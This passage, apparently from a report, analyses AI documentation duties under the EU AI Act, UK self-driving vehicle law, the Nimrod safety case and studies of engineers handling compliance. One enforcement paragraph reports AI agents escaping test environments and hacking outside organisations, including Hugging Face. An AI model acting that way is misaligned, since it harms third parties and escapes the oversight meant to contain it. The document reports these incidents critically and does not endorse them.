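This makes a record like the Annex IV file impossible. That file starts from the system's intended purpose, and the hiring company could set its 3-point limit only because it knew whom the tool would judge and for what. The developer of a general-purpose model does not know which error rates will matter, or to whom. *Annex XI* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the equivalent for general-purpose models, covers the tasks the model is meant to perform and the types of system that can include it. The developer describes how it made the model, and the company that builds a product on it has to work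 out how the product affects people.

In the wording of the European Commission's *Article 53*, a provider of a general-purpose model must:

- write technical documentation covering the model, its training and its testing, and supply it on request to national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to comply with the Act themselves
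- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

The first two duties do not apply to free and open-source models whose weights, architecture and usage information are public, unless the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, which in practice means the most advanced models.

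Like Annex IV, Annex XI requires providers to explain their key design choices, in this case for the model and its training. But it does not require them to describe trade-offs, as Annex IV does, and that description was the most useful part of the entry in the hiring example. Providers of models with systemic risk must also describe how they evaluated the model, any adversarial testing, and any adaptations, such as fine-tuning.

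### Who can read what

The developer keeps the technical documentation and does not file it with anyone, so outsiders might never read it unless the AI Office asks for it. The AI Office's request must state a legal basis and purpose and cover only what is strictly necessary.

Companies that build on the model receive less information, but they do not have to ask for it. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists what they must receive, including the model's architecture, its input limits and the type and origin of its training data. The list does not include design choices or the reasons for them. The public is entitled only to the training summary, although California also requires developers to publish information about their training data.

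### What the form asks about design

The Commission published the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* in July 2025 to help developers comply. Its transparency chapter (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) includes a form that combines the information for all the official readers. Signatories may use another format if it contains the same information. They must keep old versions of the record for ten years after the model's release.

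These are the fields of the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* that bear most directly on design choices:

| Field | What the developer describes | Recommended length | Do companies that build on the model get it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model architecture | The general type, such as a transformer | 20 words | Yes |
| Design specifications of the model | Main features, with rationale and assumptions | 100 words | No |
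| Design specifications of the training process | Stages, techniques, key choices, assumptions and what the model optimises for | 400 words | No |
| Decision rationale | How and why the developer made its key choices in training | 200 words | No |
| How data was obtained and selected | Collection, labelling and any synthetic data | 300 words | No |
| Data curation | Cleaning, filtering and other processing | 300 words | Yes |
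| Unsuitable data | Methods for detecting, for example, illegal content | 400 words | No |
| Bias | Methods for addressing identifiable biases in the data | 200 words | No |

The lengths are only recommendations, but they are short. The better entry for the CV-screening tool used about 175 words to justify a single threshold, while the recommended length for the decision rationale is 200 words for the training of an entire model. A separate chapter of the Code, on safety and security, covers the additional documentation for the most advanced models.

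The form's own example of a training description would fit many language models. It describes a model that learns to predict the next word and then trains for ten rounds on human preferences, to align it with human values and make it more useful. It gives no reason for choosing ten rounds.

A developer could still say something useful in the space. Suppose one pays people to compare pairs of answers and trains its model to write the kind they prefer. Its entry, with invented figures, might read:

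> We used 500,000 comparisons. When two answers were equally accurate, raters chose the more confident one 64% of the time. We considered removing these pairs, but users were less satisfied with a test model trained without them. We assume that a preference for confident writing does little harm in ordinary conversation.

An expert could test that assumption, and anyone planning to use the model on job applications would want to know about it. But the hiring company would not receive this entry under the form.

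The form also sets different levels of detail for different readers. The AI Office gets the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) to at least two significant figures. Companies that build on the model get only a range, such as 100 to 500 billion, even though Annex XII lists "number of parameters".

### Who signed the Code

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*, OpenAI saw the Code as a workable way to meet EU rules and expand in Europe. Signing reduces paperwork, but following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Signatories can withdraw at any time, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

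Meta refused to sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and included measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Says It Won't Sign EU's AI Code, Calling It Overreach*, 2025). The complaint about scope seems weak for the Code's design fields, because they follow Annex XI closely. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, saying that other parts of the Code would harm innovation and that its copyright provisions went too far.

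The duties still apply to companies that refuse to sign. Meta must show the Commission that it has other adequate means of complying, and xAI must do the same for transparency and copyright.

### Enforcement so far

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until a year later. For models already on the market, enforcement starts in August 2027 (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate models and order changes. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In September 2026, a spokesman said the Commission could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

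The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, infers that the Office expects developers to have their documentation ready. Mätzler also found the "simple request for information" more complicated than its name suggests.

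The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, described the Commission's requests to AI developers in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent model theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Many developers had published only a thin summary of their training data, or none.

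Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The AI Office sent the companies formal requests because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report.

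Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. One difficulty is that the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The Code likewise requires documentation to be ready only when the developer puts the model on the market. A model that escapes during testing might therefore have no Annex XI record yet.

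As of early December 2026, the AI Office does not appear to have fined any developer or found a breach of these duties. The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules that could give the office more time, because various investigative steps would restart the five-year limit for imposing a fine, up to a total of ten years.

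The questions that have become public were about security, outside evaluation, monitoring and copyright. The AI Office may also have asked developers to explain their design choices, but there is no public sign of it.

### A public system card beside the form

When developers release a new model, they often publish a system card, which is a report that mostly covers safety tests. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 is a useful comparison because the company released that model on 7 August 2025, five days after the duties began. OpenAI has released newer models since.

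In the card, OpenAI explains one choice better than the form requires. It had trained earlier models to either answer or refuse a request, depending on whether the request seemed harmful. This worked badly for subjects such as biology, where the same question can come from a student or from someone planning an attack. For GPT-5, OpenAI based the training on whether the answer was safe, so that the model could give general information and leave out dangerous details.

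The card describes the training data in much less detail. OpenAI lists broad sources, such as the public internet, partners and users, and mentions filtering for personal information and harmful content. It does not say how much data came from each source or why it chose that mix. It also omits the number of parameters and the amount of computation used for training, both of which the form requires for the AI Office.

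Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's confidential record fills these gaps or whether the reasons in it match those OpenAI gave the public. The record could contain a careful account of failed alternatives or 200 words of generalities.

### The dispute over confidentiality

In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, data and training method, citing the two main arguments for secrecy, competition and safety. The reasons behind a design may be worth more to a rival than the design itself, since they reveal which expensive experiments failed. A precise account of how a developer trained a model to refuse dangerous requests could also help someone undo that training. Article 53 accommodates much of this argument. It protects trade secrets in the documentation given to companies that build on a model, and requires authorities to keep the information they obtain confidential.

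Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere made the case for openness in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, published the same year. They scored ten major developers on 100 indicators, and the average score was 37 out of 100. They argued that secrecy makes it harder for other businesses to know whether they can safely build on a model. Rishi Bommasani, one of the index's leaders, later co-wrote the chapter that contains the form, but the chapter only encourages developers to consider publishing the information.

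If the hiring company builds on the model from the invented developer whose raters preferred confident writing, its tool may mark down qualified people who describe their work modestly. The company has to explain its own design choices in its Annex IV file, but it does not know about the developer's design choice that caused the problem.

Developers can reply that the company does not need their reasons, because it can test the finished model on CVs. The company can also ask for more information, which signatories must normally provide within 14 days if the company needs it to understand the model's limits or comply with the Act. Since August 2026, the company has also been able to complain to the AI Office about inadequate documentation, through a channel that 高 (2026) describes in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

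These options work best for a company that already suspects something. Few people would think to test for modest wording, and a question as broad as "Is there anything else we should know?" is easy to answer unhelpfully. The developer can also refuse to reveal a trade secret.

A record that only regulators can read still has some use here. An authority investigating the hiring tool can ask the AI Office to obtain the relevant parts of the model's record, then read them alongside the company's own file. No other reader could trace the problem from the rejected applicants back to the raters, but the authority would probably do so only after the tool had rejected people.

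The form could give companies the developer's reasons in general terms, without full publication, just as it already gives them a range instead of the exact number of parameters. "Our raters tended to prefer confident writing" would warn the hiring company without disclosing how the developer trained the model. Article 53 lets the Commission amend Annexes XI and XII as technology develops, so the Commission could probably require such warnings without a new law.

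## Authorising self-driving vehicles in Great Britain

The maker of a self-driving car will need the British government's permission before the car can drive on public roads with nobody watching over it, whereas the maker of a CV-screening tool will usually assess its own product before selling it in the EU. The British scheme grew out of the reform project behind the "third generation" label. Parliament passed it in 2024, but most of it is not yet in force.

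### Two sets of rules for one machine

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission published their joint report in January 2022, after a review the government commissioned in 2018 (Scottish Law Commission, *Automated vehicles*). They found that existing law separates the rules on how companies design vehicles from the rules on how people drive them. An automated driving system falls under both, because it is a part of the vehicle that also does the driving.

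Design rules cover the brakes, for example, and traffic rules require the driver to stop at a red light. Design rules did not have to require the car to recognise the colour red, because the driver did that.

The two Commissions recommended a new statute that clearly separates features that help a driver, such as adaptive cruise control, from features that drive the car themselves (Scottish Law Commission, *Legal reforms to allow safe introduction of automated vehicles announced*, 2022). While a self-driving feature is on, the person in the driving seat would be a "user-in-charge" and would not face prosecution for how the car drives. In *The Law Commission publishes Automated Vehicles report* (2022), the barrister McCormick describes this as shifting accountability from the human driver to systems of safety assurance.

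### The self-driving test

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) follows this plan. The Secretary of State for Transport may authorise a vehicle only if it passes the self-driving test, which means that it has a feature designed to let it travel autonomously and can do so safely and legally. The Act defines each of these words:

- *Autonomously* means that equipment controls the vehicle, and that nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately.
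- *Safely* means to an acceptably safe standard.
- *Legally* means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction.

The company has to persuade the Secretary of State that the risk is low enough, which is very different from the mathematical proof of compliance that Lu and colleagues associated with such proposals.

A car might pass the test for motorways in daylight but not for city streets in snow. The authorisation therefore specifies where and in what conditions the feature may drive, and whether it needs a user-in-charge.

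Every authorised vehicle must also have an "authorised self-driving entity", normally a company, that is generally responsible for making sure the vehicle continues to pass the test. The entity must be reputable, financially sound and competent. If a software update makes the car worse at recognising red lights, the entity must deal with the problem, even though the car passed the test when it was authorised. For journeys without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator must also watch for problems and respond to them.

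### Who answers for a red light

Under the Act, a self-driving car commits a "traffic infraction" if it does something that would be an offence if a human driver did it. The Act treats this hypothetical driver's state of mind as unprovable, so offences that depend on intention or knowledge do not count. A car that runs a red light because the sun is low behind the signal still commits an infraction, because that offence requires neither.

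| Situation | Who answers for the infraction |
| --- | --- |
| A person is driving | The driver, as now |
| The self-driving feature is on | The authorised company |
| The car has asked the user-in-charge to take over, and the time allowed has run out | Usually the user-in-charge |
| Nobody in the car is in charge, and the operator's breach of its licensing rules was the only cause | The licensed operator |

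In the second case, the Secretary of State can order the company to make similar infractions less likely, require it to compensate other road users, or impose a financial penalty, but no court convicts the company of running the light. The Secretary of State can also suspend or withdraw the authorisation after a single infraction.

The order to prevent similar infractions is the clearest example of responsibility moving from driver to designer. It could force the company to change how every car in its fleet recognises traffic lights, while a fine for a human driver might make one person more careful.

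The user-in-charge is still the driver for other legal purposes. The immunity does not cover a driver's condition or qualifications, so a drunk user-in-charge would still break the law.

### Offences for false or missing safety information

Now suppose the company's engineers had seen the car miss red lights in low sun during testing, and the company left this out of its application.

The company commits an offence if it gives the Secretary of State information that is false or misleading in a way that matters to safety, or if it fails to provide safety information that the regulations or a formal notice require. Information matters to safety if it would change a reasonable observer's view of how safely the car is likely to travel. The prosecution does not have to show that the company meant to mislead anyone, but the company has a defence if it proves that it took all reasonable precautions.

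The maximum sentence is five years in prison. It rises to 14 years if the missing information would have revealed a greater risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and an incident of that kind then kills or seriously injures someone. If a company commits the offence, senior managers who consented to it or connived in it are also guilty and can be imprisoned. Regulations may also require the company to name a person responsible for the information, who would be guilty too unless they had taken all reasonable precautions. The EU AI Act sets only fines for misleading information.

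Penalties this severe could tempt a company to avoid looking for problems, since it cannot withhold test results it does not have. The wording of the offence reduces this temptation. A company that told the government its car reliably recognised red lights, without ever testing it in low sun, would struggle to prove it took all reasonable precautions.

The government can also demand documents, interview employees and obtain a warrant to search the company's premises. Prosecutors generally cannot use an employee's answers against that employee, except in trials for offences such as giving false safety information. This protection should make it easier for an engineer to admit a mistake.

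The Act's authorisation scheme does not itself require the company to record why it chose one design over another. It leaves the details to regulations, which could require a design record in the form of a safety case.

### Working through one claim

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe has drafted an international regulation on automated driving systems. *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a Department for Transport consultation paper from June, describes the regulation's main requirements. To show that a system is free from unreasonable risk, manufacturers would need a safety management system, including monitoring of vehicles in use, and a structured safety case made up of claims, arguments and evidence. Authorities would also evaluate the manufacturer's test methods.

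A claim states something about the car's safety, the evidence consists of facts, and the argument explains why those facts support the claim. For military equipment, the Ministry of Defence (2007) listed factual, historical, analytical, test and judgemental information as kinds of evidence.

The company with the red-light problem might write the following, in which all the figures are invented:

> We claim that the car runs fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the red lights it meets in the approved area. We estimate that careful and competent drivers run about 1 in 10,000. Our argument is that the car carries a map of all permanent traffic lights and treats any light on the map as red if its camera cannot read it. As evidence, the car stopped at all 60,000 red lights it approached with a safety driver on board. It also stopped every time in 2,000 test-track approaches with the camera covered.

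A car that runs 1 in 20,000 red lights would have only about a 5% chance of getting through 60,000 without running one. The company can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 20,000, provided that the test drives resemble ordinary use and the software has not changed since.

A good reviewer would ask what conditions the approaches took place in. Suppose only 600 of the 60,000 were in low sun. With no failures in those 600, the company can rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 200. It would need about 30,000 failure-free approaches in low sun to support the claim for those conditions.

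The track test does not fill this gap. It shows what the car does when its camera detects nothing, but glare might make the camera register a red light as green, and the car would then have no reason to stop. The map does not help with temporary lights at roadworks either.

The company could collect more evidence, or ask for an authorisation that excludes low sun. It could also add a second camera at a different angle, and let the car enter a junction only if both cameras detect a green light. The car would then sometimes wait at a green light and annoy the drivers behind it. If the safety case recorded this trade-off, a later engineer would know why the car waits and would be less likely to mistake the behaviour for a fault and remove it.

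### The position in late 2026

The authorisation scheme was not yet in force in June 2026. The Department for Transport plans a separate consultation on how authorisation will work, and the government intends to complete the regulations in 2027. The department expects the UN regulation to take effect in early 2027, if countries adopt it. British authorities would then use it for type approval, the technical check that comes before authorisation.

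The Secretary of State also cannot authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament have approved a statement of safety principles. The Act requires the principles to aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for better road safety overall. The consultation on a draft closed on 9 September 2026.

The draft contains ten principles. For example, vehicles should obey traffic laws and the Highway Code, respond to hazards, behave predictably and interact safely with emergency services. If a company compares its car with human drivers, it should use data that represent British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. The department considered a principle on whether a company can explain what its car does, but decided that other parts of the regime should deal with explainability.

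The Law Commissions consulted on three standards for how safe self-driving vehicles should be: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. Opinions were so divided that the Commissions left the choice to ministers. The previous government then proposed the "competent and careful" standard, which 56% of respondents supported and 39% opposed.

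The new draft also requires self-driving vehicles only to match careful and competent drivers, although the Act would allow a higher standard. Critics consider this unambitious for a machine that never gets tired. The department replies that nobody has defined a higher standard, and that a stricter British rule would go beyond the UN regulation and delay cars that could save lives. It adds that careful and competent drivers are better than average, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones.

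The department rejected a numerical target, partly because the first British fleets will be too small to show whether they meet one. Britain has roughly one road death for every 200 million miles driven. A company would need about 600 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars did better than that. Fifteen cars that each covered 40,000 miles a year would take 1,000 years to drive that far.

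Assessors will therefore concentrate on how a car behaves, and two government agencies have already adapted the framework that driving examiners use. This is practical, but a short drive reveals less about software than about a human driver. Someone who copes well with one junction will usually cope with the next, whereas software can handle thousands of junctions and then fail at one where the sun is behind the traffic light, so assessors need a safety case as well as a driving test.

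Since 15 May 2026, companies have been able to apply for permits to run pilot passenger services with no driver before the full scheme starts, but the first London service does not use such a permit. Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that Uber and the British company Wayve launched the service on 3 September under ordinary private hire licences. A licensed driver sits behind the wheel and is legally responsible for the whole journey. When the service launched, nobody had completed even the first stage of the permit process in London.

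Uber and Wayve's supervised trial in London is limited to 15 cars for one year (Nordqvist, *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London*, 2026). In October the London Assembly's transport committee recommended that Transport for London issue the permits and limit fleet sizes once the full regulations are in place (EconoTimes, *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap*, 2026). For now, the person in the driving seat is still legally responsible if one of these cars runs a red light.

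### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most probably overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and ignited on a hot-air duct, in a part of the aircraft with no fire suppression system. The danger came from design changes that manufacturers made between about 1969 and 1989.

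The Nimrod aircraft's safety case took nearly four years to produce and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from *The Nimrod Review* quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the review, concluded in 2009 that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident.

Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints the review's executive summary, which criticises three organisations:

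- BAE Systems, the manufacturer, wrote most of the safety case. It left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", but gave its customer the impression that it had finished. The hot-air duct, Hazard H73, was among the hazards it had left open and unclassified.
- The Ministry of Defence team responsible for the Nimrod did not read the reports carefully. It later classed H73 as "Tolerable".
- QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading any of BAE's reports.

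Everyone involved tended to assume that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The company with 60,000 successful stops at red lights could easily make the same mistake about how its vehicles perform in low sun.

The reports marked H73 as unresolved, so a careful reader could have noticed it. As with Viper, the technical record revealed more than the customer was told. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalls that officials signed off the safety case during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. Hardly anyone at the Nimrod's home base knew the safety case existed.

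Haddon-Cave found similar faults in other military safety cases. Consultants with little practical knowledge of the equipment wrote long documents in obscure language and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. They set out to show that the equipment was safe instead of looking for ways it might be dangerous. Lord Cullen had already heard similar criticisms of railway safety cases in his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash of 1999.

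Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. His Nimrod review examined a disaster, so it cannot show how often safety cases prevent one. The Nimrod's safety case was also written decades after the aircraft was designed, whereas a car company can develop its safety case along with the car.

### What the 2024 Act has in common with the Nimrod reforms

The review proposed replacing safety cases with shorter "Risk Cases", which would only have to show that people were keeping risks as low as reasonably practicable. The armed forces would write them in-house, with a major role for the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. The review also recommended creating an independent regulator and making named people responsible for airworthiness.

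The government accepted most of this and set up the Military Aviation Authority (MAA) in April 2010. It rejected the new name as confusing and continued to rely on manufacturers for the initial design safety case. The MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations* found in 2012 that the new authority had never been fully staffed. The panel did not examine in detail whether safety cases had become shorter.

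The 2024 Act reflects some of these reforms:

| Nimrod recommendation | Closest equivalent in the Act |
| --- | --- |
| An independent regulator | The Secretary of State authorises vehicles and enforces the rules, but also leads a department that wants to avoid delaying self-driving cars |
| Named people responsible for airworthiness | One company is responsible for each vehicle, and regulations may require it to name someone responsible for its safety information |
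| A joint accident investigation branch | Inspectors investigate the causes of incidents, but not blame or liability |
| A short risk case, kept up to date throughout the aircraft's life | The company must ensure that the car keeps passing the self-driving test, but the authorisation scheme does not mention safety cases |
| A major role for front-line staff in writing the case | None in the authorisation scheme |

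The Act also requires the Secretary of State to monitor how authorised vehicles perform and publish a report every year. Monitoring could reveal a problem absent from the original safety case, if enough of these vehicles are on the road.

The offences for false or missing information go further than the Nimrod reforms. If a car company gave the government the impression that it had dealt with every hazard, when it had left 40% of them open, it would probably commit an offence. But these offences would not have addressed the other Nimrod failure, in which two organisations approved reports they had not read properly, because the Act does not make it an offence for an official to overlook a warning.

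The offences could even make careless reading more likely, because a company that fears prosecution for leaving something out has a reason to send the government everything. An official may then have to find the low-sun problem in 10,000 pages. The regulations could reduce this risk by requiring a short list of unresolved hazards at the front, most serious first, with the name of the official who has reviewed each one.

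## How engineers without legal training handle these duties

Lu and colleagues worried that engineers with no legal training now have to interpret the law as they design. To learn how engineers cope, researchers have interviewed them, surveyed them and tested them on a real regulation. The most detailed account comes from a small AI company where one of the researchers was also in charge of compliance.

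### Fourteen requirements and a 90-minute workshop

*Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) describes a startup that makes AI software for training and supporting industrial workers. About ten people work there in development and related roles. None of the company's products is high-risk under the EU AI Act, but its managers wanted to prepare in case a later one was. The company was already certified under ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, but the standard covers a company's procedures and doesn't specify for developers what each product must do.

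Simon Jarvers was both the startup's AI governance officer and a researcher at the Technical University of Munich. His co-author, Orestis Papakyriakopoulos, had no connection with the company. Jarvers condensed the parts of the Act that matter most to developers into 14 requirements under six headings: technical documentation, data governance, risk management, transparency, performance evaluation, and human oversight and monitoring.

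In November 2025, three AI engineers, four other developers and a product owner discussed the requirements in a 90-minute workshop, the longest the managers would pay for. Three small teams took two headings each, wrote down what the company already did and proposed what to do next. The whole group then placed the 14 proposals on a chart of effort against impact.

The participants also answered a survey before and after the workshop, with the same eight questions each time about whether governance helps or hinders product quality. The paper does not give the scores from either survey, so readers cannot tell how much opinions changed. After the workshop, one participant wrote that governance now seemed "less like a necessary evil", but seven of the eight participants agreed that it competes with product quality for limited time and resources. Four wanted developers and the governance officer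 to decide together how to meet new requirements, and two wanted developers to help only with carrying them out.

### What the developers did afterwards

Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos found three patterns. Some duties matched what the developers already wanted to do, the company's existing practice already met others, and the rest seemed disconnected from the work. They followed one example of each for eight weeks:

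| Duty | What the company did | Time | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logging | Two developers installed Langfuse, an open-source tool that records what an AI system does at each step | About 32 hours | Engineers can now trace errors that customers report |
| Telling users that they are dealing with AI | Staff checked the company's chatbot | About 2 hours | The chatbot's name, icon and opening message were already enough |
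| Technical documentation | The governance officer interviewed three developers and drew diagrams of the system's architecture with them | About 8 hours | The diagrams cover part of Annex IV, and the developers saw "negligible" benefit beyond compliance |

Although the logging duty was popular, the developers had little time for it. They ran into a technical problem on the first day, and the chief technology officer gave them only one more day because a customer was waiting for a delivery. The finished logs identify the customer organisation but not the individual user. For certain high-risk systems, the Act requires logs to identify the people who check the results, and adding this information could raise data protection problems.

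Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos think the developers judged the work by who benefited. They valued work that helped users or themselves, and saw little point in work that mainly helped auditors. On the chart, the group put technical documentation, data governance and formal risk management in the high-effort, low-impact corner, labelled "Money Pit". The number of hours does not explain the developers' attitudes, since logging took four times as long as the diagrams.

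However, the developers' verdict on documentation covered only diagrams of how the software fits together, which do not record why anyone built it that way. An entry like the one for the CV-screening threshold, with the rejected alternative and its error rates, might have seemed more useful. In such a small company, a developer can also just ask colleagues the reason for a choice. A design record is more useful to someone who joins years later or to an investigator, and the workshop included neither.

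The developers had difficulty with data governance and part of the documentation duty because they were unsure what was required. The company uses models trained by other firms, so its developers could not tell which of the Act's data rules applied to them. By early 2026, the Commission had also not published the simplified documentation form for small companies, so if the company wrote the full documentation straight away, it might have to redo it.

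This evidence comes from one company, which was already certified and unusually willing to prepare. No regulator was going to read its documentation, so the developers had less reason to take it seriously than the maker of a high-risk system would. They also gave their opinions to a colleague whose job was governance, in surveys that asked for their names. That probably made them more polite about governance, which makes their low opinion of the documentation more believable and their praise for the workshop less so.

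### Engineers who specialise in requirements

Requirements engineers work out what a system must do and write it down in a form others can test. This is close to what the AI Act requires of providers, so requirements engineers might find its duties easier than other engineers do.

Lai, Giesselbach and colleagues (2026), in *From Obligation to Specification*, interviewed ten experts from industry and universities, mostly in Germany, and then surveyed 15 people who worked on AI projects in various roles. Fourteen of the 15 considered the Act important for their organisation or projects, but only about two-fifths felt confident in their knowledge of it. Only one said their organisation had fully implemented its internal requirements and was monitoring them. Six relied on documented checklists, tables or wikis, and none had built automatic compliance checks into their development process.

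On a scale of 0 to 100, requirements engineers rated the burden of compliance at 30, while everyone else rated it at 50. The requirements engineers also rated their organisations as better prepared, at 60 against 38. This suggests that practice in turning vague demands into testable ones may help even without legal training. But the groups were tiny, and Lai and colleagues did not test whether the differences could be due to chance. They also recruited partly through their own contacts and had an interest in finding a need for the AI tool they were planning for this kind of work.

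People who worked on high-risk systems considered the Act more important than others did, but rated their readiness lower (40 versus 60). They may be less prepared, or they may know more about what they still have to do.

### Testing engineers on a health-privacy law

Opinions about readiness do not show whether engineers read the law correctly. Massey, Smith and colleagues tested this in *Assessing the Accuracy of Legal Implementation Readiness Decisions* in 2011 with 32 computer science graduate students. Participants had 45 minutes to check 31 requirements for iTrust, a student-built medical records system, against the technical safeguards section of the rules under HIPAA, the American health privacy law. They decided whether each requirement met its legal obligations or needed more work.

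An example in the tutorial for participants shows why compliance is hard to judge. HIPAA requires a unique name or number for each user, so that the system can track who did what. A requirement that lets users change their ID does not comply, because two people could end up with the same one. Adding "so long as the user ID remains unique" prevents two people from having the same ID at the same time, but not at different times. If a nurse gives up the ID "ward7" and a doctor takes it a month later, the log shows both people's actions under the same ID.

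Three of the researchers, who knew HIPAA well, agreed on reference answers. They accepted 16 of the 31 requirements and found 15 deficient. The students' majority vote matched the reference answers on 17 requirements, barely better than the 16 matches from approving everything. The majority identified only three of the 15 deficient requirements. The students also hardly agreed with each other, scoring 0.08 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

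The researchers repeated the study with new students, then tried a version in which a group discussed each requirement and had to agree unanimously before approving it. Massey, in *Legal Requirements Metrics for Compliance Analysis*, a 2014 dissertation, describes all three studies, and Massey, Otto and Antón (2015), in *Evaluating Legal Implementation Readiness Decision-making*, summarise the results. The counts below follow from the rates they published:

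| Study | Participants | Method | Matched the experts, of 31 | Deficient requirements caught, of 15 | Sound requirements rejected, of 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 32 | Majority vote | 17 (55%) | 3 | 2 |
| Repeat | 34 | Majority vote | 20 (65%) | 5 | 1 |
| Discussion | 14 | Unanimous agreement | 17 (55%) | 12 | 11 |

Discussion made the students more cautious but not more accurate. They rejected 23 of the 31 requirements, including most of the deficient ones but also most of the sound ones. For a company, this would be safer than the first result, but it would mean paying engineers to improve requirements that were already good enough.

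The 2015 summary also reports that the best possible voting threshold, chosen with hindsight, would have raised the first two groups' matches to 68% and 71%. A real team could not choose its threshold this way because it would not have the experts' answers.

Massey and colleagues concluded that experts are "an absolute necessity". Their results support this for beginners working alone or with other beginners, but do not show how experienced engineers would perform. The researchers did not ask about the students' industry experience, and the students could not look anything up or consult a lawyer. The studies had no comparison group of lawyers or practising engineers, and the researchers call them case studies, not controlled experiments.

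The reference answers are open to question too. The three experts disagreed about 12 of the 31 requirements before they discussed their answers. One of the 12 required iTrust to log every new employee account and the administrator who created it. Two experts accepted it, but the third changed their minds by pointing out that HIPAA requires systems to record "activity", which could include failed attempts to create an account. Massey accepts that no objectively correct set of answers exists.

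The researchers also made a legal mistake. When a participant asked what "addressable" meant in the regulation, they replied that the general idea had to be present but engineers could decide some of the details. Under another section of HIPAA, "addressable" means that an organisation can use an equivalent measure, or explain why it needs none, if the one described is not reasonable and appropriate for its system. An engineer could easily miss this definition because the word looks ordinary.

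### Getting legal advice to the people who write the code

If experts are necessary, engineers still have to be able to talk to them. For *Those things are written by lawyers, and programmers are reading that* (2024), Horstmann, Domiks and colleagues interviewed ten software developers, ten privacy experts and ten team coordinators, such as product managers, from 16 countries. They asked how legal requirements reach developers and gave them sample tasks, such as making sure a database deletes personal data on time.

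Developers and privacy experts often did not speak directly. The expert wrote the requirements, and a coordinator, who usually knew more about software than about law, passed them on to the developers. One coordinator said that a ten-word legal question often had to be broken down into five or six simpler questions before anyone could answer it.

Seven of the ten developers did not know privacy law or its main concepts well, although they had to implement its requirements. Several talked about encryption when asked about privacy. Encryption protects customers' data from thieves, but it doesn't stop the company from using the data for advertising without permission. Developers wanted concrete steps like those they get from security specialists, but the privacy experts often lacked the technical knowledge to write them.

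Relations between experts and developers could also be poor. Six of the ten experts said that developers saw them as a disruption. Four described projects that brought them in only after the product was in use, when changing the design is likely to cost the most. Some developers complained that nobody involved them in the discussion and they had no one to ask.

Companies also rarely checked whether finished systems met the privacy requirements set earlier. One developer had never seen anyone formally assess this, even in large organisations. Without such an assessment, the design record could describe a measure that the developers misunderstood or never built, and nobody would notice until something went wrong.

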